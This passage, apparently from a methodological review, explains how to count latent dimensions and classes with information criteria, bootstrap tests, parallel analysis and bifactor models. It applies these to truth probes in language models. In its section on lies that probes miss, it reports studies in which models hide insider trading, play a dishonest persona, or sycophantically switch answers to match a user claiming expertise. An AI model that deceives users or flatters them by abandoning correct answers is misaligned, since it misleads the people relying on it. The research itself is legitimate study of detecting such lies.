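For dimensions there is a deeper problem. The usual derivations of AIC and BIC assume that a small change in any parameter changes the model's predictions, and this can fail badly when the model has more dimensions than it needs. Suppose ten yes-or-no indicators all depend on one dimension. The true model has 20 parameters, a slope and a constant for each indicator. A two-dimensional model has 29, once the researcher has fixed the rotation of the axes. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (Suzuki, 2026) proves that only 20 independent changes have a first-order effect on the predictions, however many dimensions the fitted model allows. The penalty therefore includes nine parameters that barely affect the predictions near the true values. AIC and BIC may still choose well in practice, but researchers need simulations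 to check this because the standard theory doesn't guarantee it.

Suzuki also proves that when each indicator measures only one dimension, every dimension needs at least three indicators to avoid another problem of this kind. So two probes that agree only with each other are weak evidence for a new dimension.

### Testing one more class or dimension

The classical way to compare two nested models is a likelihood ratio test, which doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. That distribution describes the gains that useless parameters produce by chance. Chen, Moustaki and Zhang (2020), in *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables*, simulated 5,000 datasets from a model with one factor and six continuous indicators. The test should have wrongly added a second factor 5% of the time, but it did so 10.8% of the time, even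 with 5,000 cases in each dataset. The chi-square distribution also failed for yes-or-no indicators.

Positions on the second dimension are spread evenly around zero, so reversing the sign of every slope on it leaves all predictions unchanged. The effect of the slopes is therefore flat at zero, which the chi-square result does not allow for. Extra classes cause a similar problem, because the response probabilities of an empty class can take any value without affecting the fit.

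The bootstrap likelihood ratio test uses simulation instead of the chi-square distribution. To compare two classes with three, the researcher fits both models and records the gain in fit from the third class. The researcher then simulates several hundred datasets from the fitted two-class model and fits both models to each one. These simulated gains show how much a third class improves fit when only two exist. If just 2 of 500 simulated gains are at least as large as the real one, two classes are probably too few, and the researcher then compares three with four. *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007) reports that this test was very consistent in simulations with 200, 500 and 1,000 cases, and that BIC was the best of the information criteria.

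The simulated data obey local independence, which real data may violate. If two probes share errors, a third class can improve the fit by absorbing those errors, and the test will wrongly favor adding it. The procedure also requires hundreds of fits, each of which can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. If this happens more often in the simulated data than in the real data, the simulated gains come out too small and the researcher adds too many classes.

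Many researchers use a faster approximation, the adjusted Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test. Sorgente and colleagues found it in 44% of latent class analyses and the bootstrap in 24%. The approximate test can miss rare groups. In *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, Lubke and Neale (2006) simulated 100 datasets with two groups that lay close together and held 90% and 10% of the cases. The test failed to support the second group in 95 of them, but found it every time when the groups were equal in size. A "neither" state might well be a small class of this kind.

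All these comparisons are relative, so the best-ranked model may still fit badly. A test of absolute fit compares the model with the observed frequency of every answer pattern. Chen, Moustaki and Zhang found that the chi-square distribution worked well for this test with six yes-or-no indicators, which have only 64 possible patterns. Twenty indicators have more than a million, and nearly all of them never occur in a realistic dataset, so the test becomes unreliable. Researchers can then test only the frequencies for single indicators and small groups of them.

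### Held-out prediction

Another option is to fit each model to some of the propositions and score its predictions for the rest, usually by the average log probability it assigned to the observed data. A useless dimension fits noise in the first set, so it doesn't improve predictions for the second.

New propositions have no estimated position on the scale. The researcher can average the prediction over all positions, as in the likelihood formula, or estimate each proposition's position from some of its indicators and predict the others. The second option is closer to how people would use the measurement.

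If "Toronto is in Canada" is in the training set and "Ottawa is in Canada" is in the test set, a dimension for Canadian cities will improve the predictions. Putting all the propositions about a topic in the same set prevents this. Rare states cause the opposite problem. If 2% of propositions are in a "neither" state, adding that state to the model will barely improve the average score. Scoring those propositions separately is worthwhile if the researcher can identify them in advance.

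### Parallel analysis

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. It starts by computing eigenvalues from the correlations between indicators. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, in units of one indicator's variance. If six indicators all correlate at 0.5 with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 3.5 and the other five are 0.5 each.

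With unlimited data, unrelated indicators would all have eigenvalues of 1. In a finite sample, some are above 1 by chance. The researcher therefore generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and compares their eigenvalues with the real ones by rank, largest with largest, second largest with second largest. A common rule, used in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), is to keep a dimension if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses parallel analysis to choose five factors for a table of benchmark scores.

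The largest eigenvalue from random data depends heavily on the size of the table. It is about 1.1 for a table with 1,000 rows and six columns, and over 20 for one with 29 rows and 428 columns.

One weakness of parallel analysis is that its random tables contain no dimensions, while a test for a second dimension should use data with one dimension as the comparison. A strong first dimension takes up most of the variance and leaves less for the others, so parallel analysis can miss a real but smaller one. Different versions of the method can also give different results. On eight safety-related indicators, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* finds three factors with one version and two with another, while a separate measure shows unsatisfactory fit at every number of factors tried. The paper concludes that there are "at least two", which seems right.

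Ordinary correlations between yes-or-no indicators are lower when one gets many more yes answers than the other, even if a single dimension governs both. Indicators with many yes answers then form one cluster and those with few form another, and the analysis produces a spurious dimension of difficulty. Tetrachoric correlations correct for this by estimating the correlation between the continuous quantities behind the answers, but they need many cases.

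### Association left over after one dimension

Suppose the researcher has fitted one dimension. If it is enough, nothing else should connect the indicators. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a study of a difficult AI benchmark, checks this by converting each indicator's discrimination a into a loading, its approximate correlation with the dimension:

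λ = a / √(1 + a²)

Two indicators with loadings λ₁ and λ₂ should correlate at λ₁λ₂. Two probes with a discrimination of 1 each have a loading of 0.71, so their expected correlation is 0.50. An observed correlation of 0.65 would leave 0.15 unexplained. The study compares the unexplained correlations for pairs of questions in the same subject area with those for pairs in different areas. With truth probes, a researcher could compare pairs in the same language with pairs in different languages.

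This method shows where a model fails as well as whether it does. If the researcher correlates prediction errors instead, as in the Swedish questionnaire described earlier, the leftover correlations are slightly negative even when the model is right, because the same indicators also determine the estimated positions. With J indicators, these correlations average about −1/(J − 1). For the questionnaire's 23 items, the expected average is −0.045, almost exactly what was observed. With only six probes it would be −0.20, so a leftover correlation of zero would already be a reason to doubt the model.

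*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) examines both the average size of the residuals and the two largest eigenvalues. It sensibly treats these measures as exploratory, using them only to flag test subjects for which one dimension needs a closer look.

### General and specific factors

With enough data, some leftover association will nearly always be statistically significant. The bifactor model describes it without giving up the main dimension. Each indicator depends on a general factor θ, which affects all of them, and on one specific factor u, which affects only the group to which the indicator belongs:

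P(yes) = σ(d + aθ + su)

Here a is the indicator's slope on the general factor and s is its slope on the specific factor. The factors are independent. With nine truth probes, three each in English, French and German, the general factor might be how strongly the language model holds a proposition. Each specific factor would capture whatever else the three probes in one language share.

To see how much the specific factors matter, suppose every general slope is 2, every specific slope is 0.5, and every factor has a variance of 1. The sum of the nine log-odds is then 18θ + 1.5(u₁ + u₂ + u₃), plus a constant. The general factor contributes 18² = 324 to the variance and the three specific factors contribute 6.75, so 98% of the variance comes from the general factor. Reporting one number per proposition and ignoring language therefore loses very little. If the specific slopes were also 2, the general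 factor's share would fall to 75%. With those slopes and only the three English probes, it would be 50%, and one number would be a poor summary.

Data that strictly have four dimensions can thus fairly be called "essentially one-dimensional". *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) explains the formal version of this idea, which looks for dominant dimensions by measuring how much pairs of items still vary together once the latent score is known. In the nine-probe example, probes in the same language do still vary together, but only slightly.

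Whether a specific factor is small enough to ignore depends on the purpose. A specific factor for negated statements may hardly affect a ranking of 1,000 propositions and still be crucial to someone who wants to know how the model handles negation. The size of the general factor also doesn't show what the factor represents, since the factor includes any bias that all nine probes share.

### Indicators that behave differently across groups

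Bramlett (2018) defines differential item functioning as an item giving different results for people who have the same level of a trait. The classic example is a test question that is harder for one group of students than for another of equal ability, perhaps because it mentions an unfamiliar sport.

Truth probes can have the same fault. The groups are then subjects, such as geography and medicine, and the items are probes. Consider a probe trained on cities and applied to medical claims that the model holds just as strongly:

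| How the probe works | Chance of "true" at θ = −1 | Chance of "true" at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In geography (a = 2, b = 0) | 12% | 88% |
| In medicine, if its difficulty rises to 1.5 | 1% | 27% |
| In medicine, if its discrimination falls to 0.3 | 43% | 57% |

In the second row, the probe still ranks medical claims well, but its threshold is in the wrong place, and moving it would fix the problem. In the third row, the probe barely responds to belief, so changing the threshold would not help. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change between tasks, which gives reason to expect both problems.

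Lower accuracy in medicine does not prove that a probe has either fault. The language model may hold fewer medical truths, so even a perfect probe would score worse against the answer key. To separate the two explanations, the researcher can match medical and geographical propositions on θ, estimated from other indicators, and check whether the suspect probe treats matched propositions alike. The Rasch model allows a simpler check. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if the Rasch model holds, researchers can estimate an item's difficulty from any sample of cases. Estimates from medical and geographical propositions should then agree, apart from sampling error and the choice of zero.

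Matching requires some indicators, which test designers call anchors, that work the same way in both subjects. If every probe scores medical claims 1.5 units too low, the data look exactly as they would if the model believed those claims less, and collecting more data cannot distinguish the two cases. Anchors therefore need support from outside the model, such as bets or other decisions about the same propositions.

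### Classes or a continuum

Classes and continuous scales can produce the same correlations, so a good fit with three classes does not show that the language model has three belief states.

The algebra is short. Suppose there are two classes with shares π and 1 − π, and that the average of indicator j differs between them by d_j. Within each class the indicators are unrelated. Across all the cases, the covariance of indicators j and k is then

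π(1 − π) d_j d_k

A model with one continuous factor gives indicators j and k a covariance of λ_jλ_k. If we set λ_j = √(π(1 − π)) d_j, this equals the covariance from the two-class model for every pair. For example, two equal classes that differ by 2 on one indicator and by 1 on another have a covariance of 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and so does a factor with loadings of 1 and 0.5. Lubke and Neale state the general result, from earlier work by Bartholomew, that K classes imply the same covariances as K − 1 factors. They warn that if a population consists of six classes, a factor analysis will probably find five dimensions and fit well.

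For yes-or-no indicators, the Rasch model has a similar equivalence, and this one covers the whole distribution of answers. *Consistent Estimation in the Rasch Model based on Nonparametric Margins* (Follmann, 1988) shows that, with m items, any distribution of positions within a bounded range gives the same distribution of answers as one with at most (m + 2)/2 separate positions. Ten probes that follow the Rasch model therefore cannot distinguish a smooth continuum from six classes located at points along it.

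This is because, under the Rasch model, the distribution of positions affects the data only through how often each total number of yes answers occurs. Ten items have eleven possible totals, whose shares must add up to one, so only ten shares are free to vary. Six located classes have eleven free parameters, six positions and five sizes, which are enough to match those ten shares.

Factor and profile models are easier to tell apart using the full data than using covariances alone. A factor model with the usual assumptions produces bell-shaped data, while well-separated classes produce several humps. Researchers fit the models by maximum likelihood, which uses the whole distribution. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* (2011) finds that a two-class profile model fitted this way to data from one continuous factor underestimates the covariances. Researchers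 can then detect the wrong model from the association it leaves unexplained.

Lubke and Neale measured how often fit identifies the right model. They used ten continuous indicators and about 200 cases per class, and compared class models, factor models and mixtures of the two. The table gives the share of 100 datasets in which each criterion ranked the correct model first:

| True model | AIC | BIC |
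|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 1.5 standard deviations apart | 11% | 0% |
| Two classes, 3 apart | 12% | 97% |
| One continuous factor | 33% | 93% |
| Two classes with a factor inside each, 1.5 apart | 52% | 0% |
| Two classes with a factor inside each, 3 apart | 100% | 100% |

(In the last two rows, the indicators' baselines also differed between the classes.)

When two classes were close together, BIC usually favored one continuous factor. The estimates gave reason to doubt that result, since the factor explained only 2% to 23% of the variance of each indicator. The most common mistake in the study was to find classes in data that came from one factor. If the researcher fitted only class models to such data, three classes came out best, and nothing in the output looked wrong. Larger samples made this error worse, because more data can support dividing the same continuum into more classes.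 Anyone who wants to claim that belief comes in classes should therefore fit factor models too.

The order of the classes is better evidence than fit. In *Using Latent Class Analysis to Justify a Latent Continuum in Item Development*, Verkuilen, McCluskey and colleagues simulated 5,000 test-takers with a continuous ability answering ten yes-or-no questions. Three classes fitted these data well, and the continuum's BIC was only 22 points better, out of about 54,000. But the classes had the same order on all ten questions, as slices of a continuum should. In another simulation, the middle class did worse than the bottom class on four questions, as students with a particular misconception might. The continuum then fitted badly, and its BIC was more than 1,000 points worse than that of the classes. A change of order like this is evidence against a single scale, although two scales might explain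 it as well as classes do.

This matters for the "neither" state, which is easy to confuse with half-belief. If probes label a statement "true" only when support is strong, they will label neither a half-believed statement nor its negation "true". The same happens with a claim about an invented city. A class with this pattern could therefore be a separate state or the middle of a scale. One test is to compare claims about invented cities with claims about the color of a marble drawn from a bag with equal numbers of red and blue marbles. If the two kinds of claim look alike on every indicator, there is no reason to give the invented claims a class of their own.

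The language model's behaviour can also help test whether a class fully describes its beliefs. If members of the class have different readings, and those differences predict which bets the model accepts, then the class leaves out a degree of belief. If the differences predict nothing, the class may be a full description.

### Cautions for activations

A handful of planned indicators is a much better starting point for these tests than the raw numbers in an activation. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 statements, the correlation matrix has at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues, and thousands of correlations are determined by the others. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports this problem with 428 questions and 29 language models. Its matrix of tetrachoric correlations was unusable for a standard factor model because the measures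 of fit would have been invalid.

Even with unlimited statements, the dimensions of raw activations would mostly reflect differences in the text. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) ran a factor analysis on the meanings of 50 personality questions, representing each question with 4,096 numbers produced by a language model. Their criteria for choosing the number of factors tied between five and six. Some of these factors closely matched those in the answers of 874,434 people, and others did not. Questions about the same trait that people answer in opposite ways had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for questions about different traits, so the similarities gave little sign that the answers would be reversed. If activations behave similarly, "Toronto is in Canada" and its negation may differ little on the largest dimensions, and a dimension for truth could be small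 and rank far below them.

Correlated indicators can make the estimated number of dimensions too high or too low. If a researcher reads one wording from 32 layers, the readings share most of their errors, so the first eigenvalue is huge and the data look one-dimensional whatever the structure of belief. With four wordings and eight layers each, every wording adds its own cluster of shared errors, and the tests may indicate several dimensions. A bifactor model with one specific factor per wording would handle the second case but not the first, which has only one cluster.

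Researchers also tend to try every layer and report the one with the clearest result. If a test wrongly finds a second dimension 5% of the time, and we apply it to 32 unrelated layers, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Real layers are related, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Picking the layer where a single truth direction is most accurate favours a one-dimensional answer. The remedy is to choose the layer using one set of propositions and run the test on another set that shares no subjects with the first.

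Finally, the mix of subjects in a dataset can create dimensions. For example, two probes might be unrelated within geography and within medicine, but both score geographical statements two standard deviations higher than medical ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the probes correlate at 0.5, and the analysis produces a dimension that only separates the subjects. Subtracting each probe's average score for each subject removes this dimension, but it also removes real differences in belief unless the subjects contain similar shares of believed and disbelieved propositions.

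A narrow mix of statements hides dimensions just as easily. No test can find a dimension for negation without negated statements, or a "neither" class without unfamiliar names. The researcher should therefore vary truth, negation, subject and familiarity independently, and repeat the tests leaving out one kind of statement each time. If a dimension disappears when the medical statements are left out, it may reflect something about medicine or about how the probes respond to medical text. The check for differential item functioning can distinguish the two.

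## How many truth dimensions language models show

Few researchers who have counted truth dimensions in language models used the tests described above. Most trained a probe on one kind of statement, tried it on another, and compared the directions they found. If the probe fails on the new statements, truth lies along a different direction there, but this doesn't show that belief has a second dimension. A dimension is an independent quantity that varies from one proposition to the next, and a model can represent the same quantity along several directions in activation space.

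### Negated statements

The best-known second direction comes from negation. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler argued in 2024 that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones because truth occupies two directions. A general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, separates affirmative statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

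τ t_G + τp t_P

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicago is in Canada | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Toronto is not in Canada | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicago is not in Canada | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column shows that t_P tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not". True and false affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P, which is the direction a probe finds for them. True and false negated statements separate along t_G − t_P.

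Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The direction for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements of new facts and 0.079 on negated ones. It still carries information about negated statements, because it ranks them almost backwards and reversing it would give 0.921. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated statements.

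The directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they point partly in opposite directions. If they are equally long, t_P accounts for 71% of their squared length and t_G for 29%. Vicidomini also mixed affirmative and negated pairs, without labelling which were negated, and looked for the direction along which true and false members differed most. That direction nearly matched t_P (cosine 0.959) and had little overlap with t_G (cosine 0.157). A researcher who kept only the largest direction would therefore have chosen one that classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

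Schouten and Bloem found three directions in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model four versions of a statement about each city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and looked for directions along which the versions differed most relative to the overall spread of the activations. The first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated statements by whether the claim was true with any "not" removed, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements. These correspond to τ, τp and p in the table. The third carries no information about truth by itself. The averages of four groups can differ along at most three independent directions, so this design could not have shown more than three from group averages.

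Their method gives each direction an eigenvalue, which helps show whether contrast pairs differ in one feature or several. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue stood out. For COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two stood out. The first COPA direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones, and the second picked the plausible answer 70% of the time. An extra direction may therefore come from how the dataset was written.

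### Polarity as a wording factor

Questionnaire designers have a related problem. A questionnaire might include both "I enjoy meeting new people" and "I do not enjoy meeting new people", and the researcher reverses the scores of the negated items before adding up the total. Even then, the negated items often correlate with one another more than the trait predicts, because some people overlook the "not" or tend to agree with anything. A specific factor for negative wording can account for this extra correlation.

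The two directions of Bürger and colleagues do not require such a factor. Let B be 1 if the language model believes the claim without "not" and −1 if it disbelieves it. If the model is right about the facts, B equals τp, and the truth-related part of the activation becomes

Bp t_G + B t_P

Only one quantity, B, now varies between propositions. Suppose a researcher applies the probe for affirmative statements to both versions of every claim, and the cosine between the two truth directions is −0.415, as in Vicidomini's model. The affirmative version then scores B, in suitable units, and the negated version scores 0.415B. An item response model can fit both sets of scores with one dimension by giving the negated column a smaller slope with an unexpected sign.

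A real wording factor would exist only if negation affected some propositions differently from others. For example, a model might process "not" correctly in short sentences about cities but overlook it in long medical ones. Several negated wordings of the same medical claim would then share an error that the affirmative wordings lack. AUROC cannot detect this because it compares true statements with false ones and does not measure how readings of the same proposition vary together. Leftover correlations among the negated columns would be evidence of a wording factor, but none of these studies reports testing for them.

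It is also uncertain whether t_P has anything to do with belief. "Toronto" occurs with "Canada" in text more often than "Chicago" does. A direction that tracks this association would give the same readings as t_P on city statements.

### Changes with layer and model

The balance between t_G and t_P changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes' AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they began to work only in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. After that, t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a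 transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negation to limited model capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

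The result for Llama-2-7B does not show that the model lacks a general truth direction, though the trend may be real. Bao and colleagues used activations from layer 12. Schouten and Bloem used layer 16 of the same model, included both affirmative and negated statements when they searched for directions, and found one that separates true from false city statements regardless of negation. The probes might therefore have succeeded at a deeper layer or with more varied training data.

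### Subjects and tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the strongest case for many truth directions. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained a probe for each dataset to tell right answers from wrong ones using Qwen's activation at the end of each answer.

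The probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly failed on dissimilar ones. Nearly all pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When Azizian and colleagues forced each probe to use as few of the activation's 3,584 numbers as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the other six directions also did much worse, as did a more complex classifier with 16 small networks. Azizian and colleagues then set a strict threshold so that the probe would rarely accept a wrong answer on an unfamiliar task. It accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of right ones.

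These probes measure whether an answer is correct, not whether the model believes it. Arithmetic errors may come from slips in calculation and biology errors from missing knowledge, so the signs of an error could differ between tasks even if the model represented belief the same way in all of them.

Poulis and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by giving the model finished statements to read. They used sums, statements about single cities, and counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. On the five-city counting task, a probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the two-city probe missed. But for expressions with three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 under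 one prompt. The model may not have worked out the answers to these expressions, so a low probe score on them is not evidence of a separate direction.

Instructions also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple city statements, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, though different wordings of the question gave similar directions. With any of the questions they tried, probes trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 1.0 on statements about cities, including negations and conjunctions. Arithmetic and geography can therefore share a truth direction, at least when the prompt asks the model to judge the statement.

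### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile these findings. They suggest that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, some of which work everywhere, some in several domains and some in only one. Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
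|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | a judgement that an action is or is not wrong |

Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also worked on some tests in which the model itself lies, such as hiding insider trading, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie, described below. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each, including those two. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain merely fails to find them.

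That conclusion needs care, because joint training can succeed even when domains share no truth direction. For example, suppose seven subjects have truth directions that are all at right angles. In each subject, true statements lie at 1 along that subject's direction and false ones at −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 in every direction. A probe along the sum of the seven directions separates true from false in each subject with an AUROC of 0.96. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments, where adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

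Transfer to a domain left out of training is better evidence of a shared direction, and by that standard the five kinds of truth do share one.

### Lies that the probes miss

To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics. They then asked it again, adding a message from a user who claimed expertise, for example as a physics professor at Stanford, and favoured a particular answer. The model switched from its original answer to the user's in 8.5% of cases. Each of these cases had a control with the same question and user biography, in which the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

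Probes trained on the five kinds of truth were almost useless for telling these cases apart. A probe trained directly on these cases scored above 0.95, so the activations do differ. But the experiment assumes that the model still believes its first answer. A sensible person might change their mind after hearing a professor's opinion, and would then be honest in repeating it. The model deferred more often when it was less confident, as we'd expect if it were sometimes persuaded. If it was, an ordinary truth probe should not detect a lie in those answers.

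In the other dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so true ones count as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. As with negation, a score below chance is informative, since reversing the probe gives 0.72. The probe appears to have learned something about literal truth with the labels swapped. Literal truth and honesty toward the user are different properties, so a researcher who includes indicators of both in one table should expect two dimensions.

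Sycophancy also separates from other kinds of truth during post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on all the kinds except ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the assistant versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why assistants are more sycophantic. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that the number of directions a researcher finds can depend on how developers trained the model.

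### Comparing directions

Ordinary cosines can make two probes look unrelated when they give nearly the same scores. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine is −0.92, so they seem almost opposite. But the second coordinate hardly varies, and both probes mostly report the first. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

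similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

In the example, this gives 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations in these experiments had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 directions, so most of an ordinary cosine came from directions along which the activations barely varied.

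The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. This makes the 98% less surprising, because one of the two probes was trained on the test dataset and separates its statements almost perfectly. Any probe that correlates strongly with it must also separate them well. The result is still useful because a factor model uses correlations between indicators rather than angles between directions. It also weakens the geometric argument of Azizian and colleagues, though not their finding that the probes failed to transfer.

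### Many accurate directions, one dimension

Counting truth dimensions by repeatedly finding an accurate probe, removing its direction from the activations, and training another may be misleading. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, did this with Contrast-Consistent Search, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds the probes were still nearly as accurate as the first, especially in UnifiedQA, where accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% in the second round.

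Roger then removed a single direction, the difference of means between true and false statements. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both Contrast-Consistent Search and probes trained with labels.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Let an activation have 20 coordinates, each equal to 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each coordinate alone classifies 97.7% of statements correctly, so there are 20 accurate probes at right angles to one another, all measuring the same thing. The difference between the true and false means points equally along all 20 coordinates. Removing that direction subtracts the coordinates' average from each one, which leaves only noise.

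In a reply to Roger, one of the inventors of Contrast-Consistent Search asked how many of the 20 directions are functionally equivalent. If they all sort statements into the same two groups, the differences between them hardly matter. Roger also found that random directions reached 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when the better of the two possible labellings was chosen, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a direction is special.

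However, Roger's result does not prove that truth has one dimension. Two averages define one line whatever the structure of the data. If geography and medicine had perpendicular truth directions, removing the difference of means for the combined data would stop any linear probe trained on both subjects from working, but a probe trained on geography alone would still work.

Ying and colleagues ran both kinds of removal. In the first, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction and repeated the process, which gave five perpendicular directions that were accurate in every domain. By the argument above, these might all reflect one quantity. The second is more informative because a single shared direction cannot explain its results. When they erased all linear information about one kind of truth, new probes for that kind performed at chance. Probes for the other kinds stayed almost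 perfect on their own data, but they stopped transferring to some domains and still transferred to others.

### Directions that change answers

A direction could matter more if shifting activations along it changes what the model does. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of right to wrong by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%, both small effects. The questions were all factual, which favours directions from factual datasets, and the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The method used to find a direction may matter too, since Marks and Tegmark found that directions with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their effect on a model's answers.

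Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for several directions that all change answers. They asked models to say "Yes" to true statements and "No" to false ones. Training then looked for up to five perpendicular directions such that adding any of them turned "No" into "Yes", removing any of them turned "Yes" into "No", and unrelated behaviour stayed the same. All mixtures of the directions with non-negative weights form a "truth cone". Yu and colleagues sampled 64 mixtures from each cone and measured how often the answer switched:

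| Model | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 53.7% | 27.1% |

The larger models thus have at least five perpendicular directions that control the answer. The method requires the directions to be perpendicular, so this is not evidence that they represent different things. Even if a model computed its answer from a single direction r, five perpendicular directions could each have a cosine of 0.45 with r, and a large enough push along any of them would change the answer.

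The directions may not represent truth. A direction that only makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would also pass both tests, because the method adds the direction to false statements and subtracts it from true ones. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish the two explanations, because only a yes-saying direction would still make "Yes" more likely when added.

### Knowledge and the number of dimensions

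Vicidomini proposes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less. The evidence is the gap in AUROC between an ordinary linear probe and a single axis found from pairs of true and false statements. CounterFact is a collection of facts with true and false completions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B could produce about a third of these facts. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

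| Statements | Single axis | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The gap is only 0.011 larger on CounterFact than on the common facts. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of one AUROC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs, and the set of common facts had only 45. The large gap appears only when the statements come from two different sources, which suggests that it results from mixing material rather than from the model's ignorance of the facts.

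Vicidomini also reports that the gap shrinks within a model family as knowledge increases. Two Llama models fit this pattern, with gaps of 0.141 and 0.118. But in the Gemma family, the model with slightly less knowledge had the smaller gap, 0.007 against 0.098, and of the two Granite models, the one with more knowledge had a slightly larger gap.

A more basic problem is that a linear probe also reads only one direction, so the gap compares two single directions, one of which was fitted with more information. The gap may show that the simple axis picks up interference from other features, as Marks and Tegmark described for the difference of means, but it doesn't show how many truth dimensions the model has.

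### A general factor with specific factors

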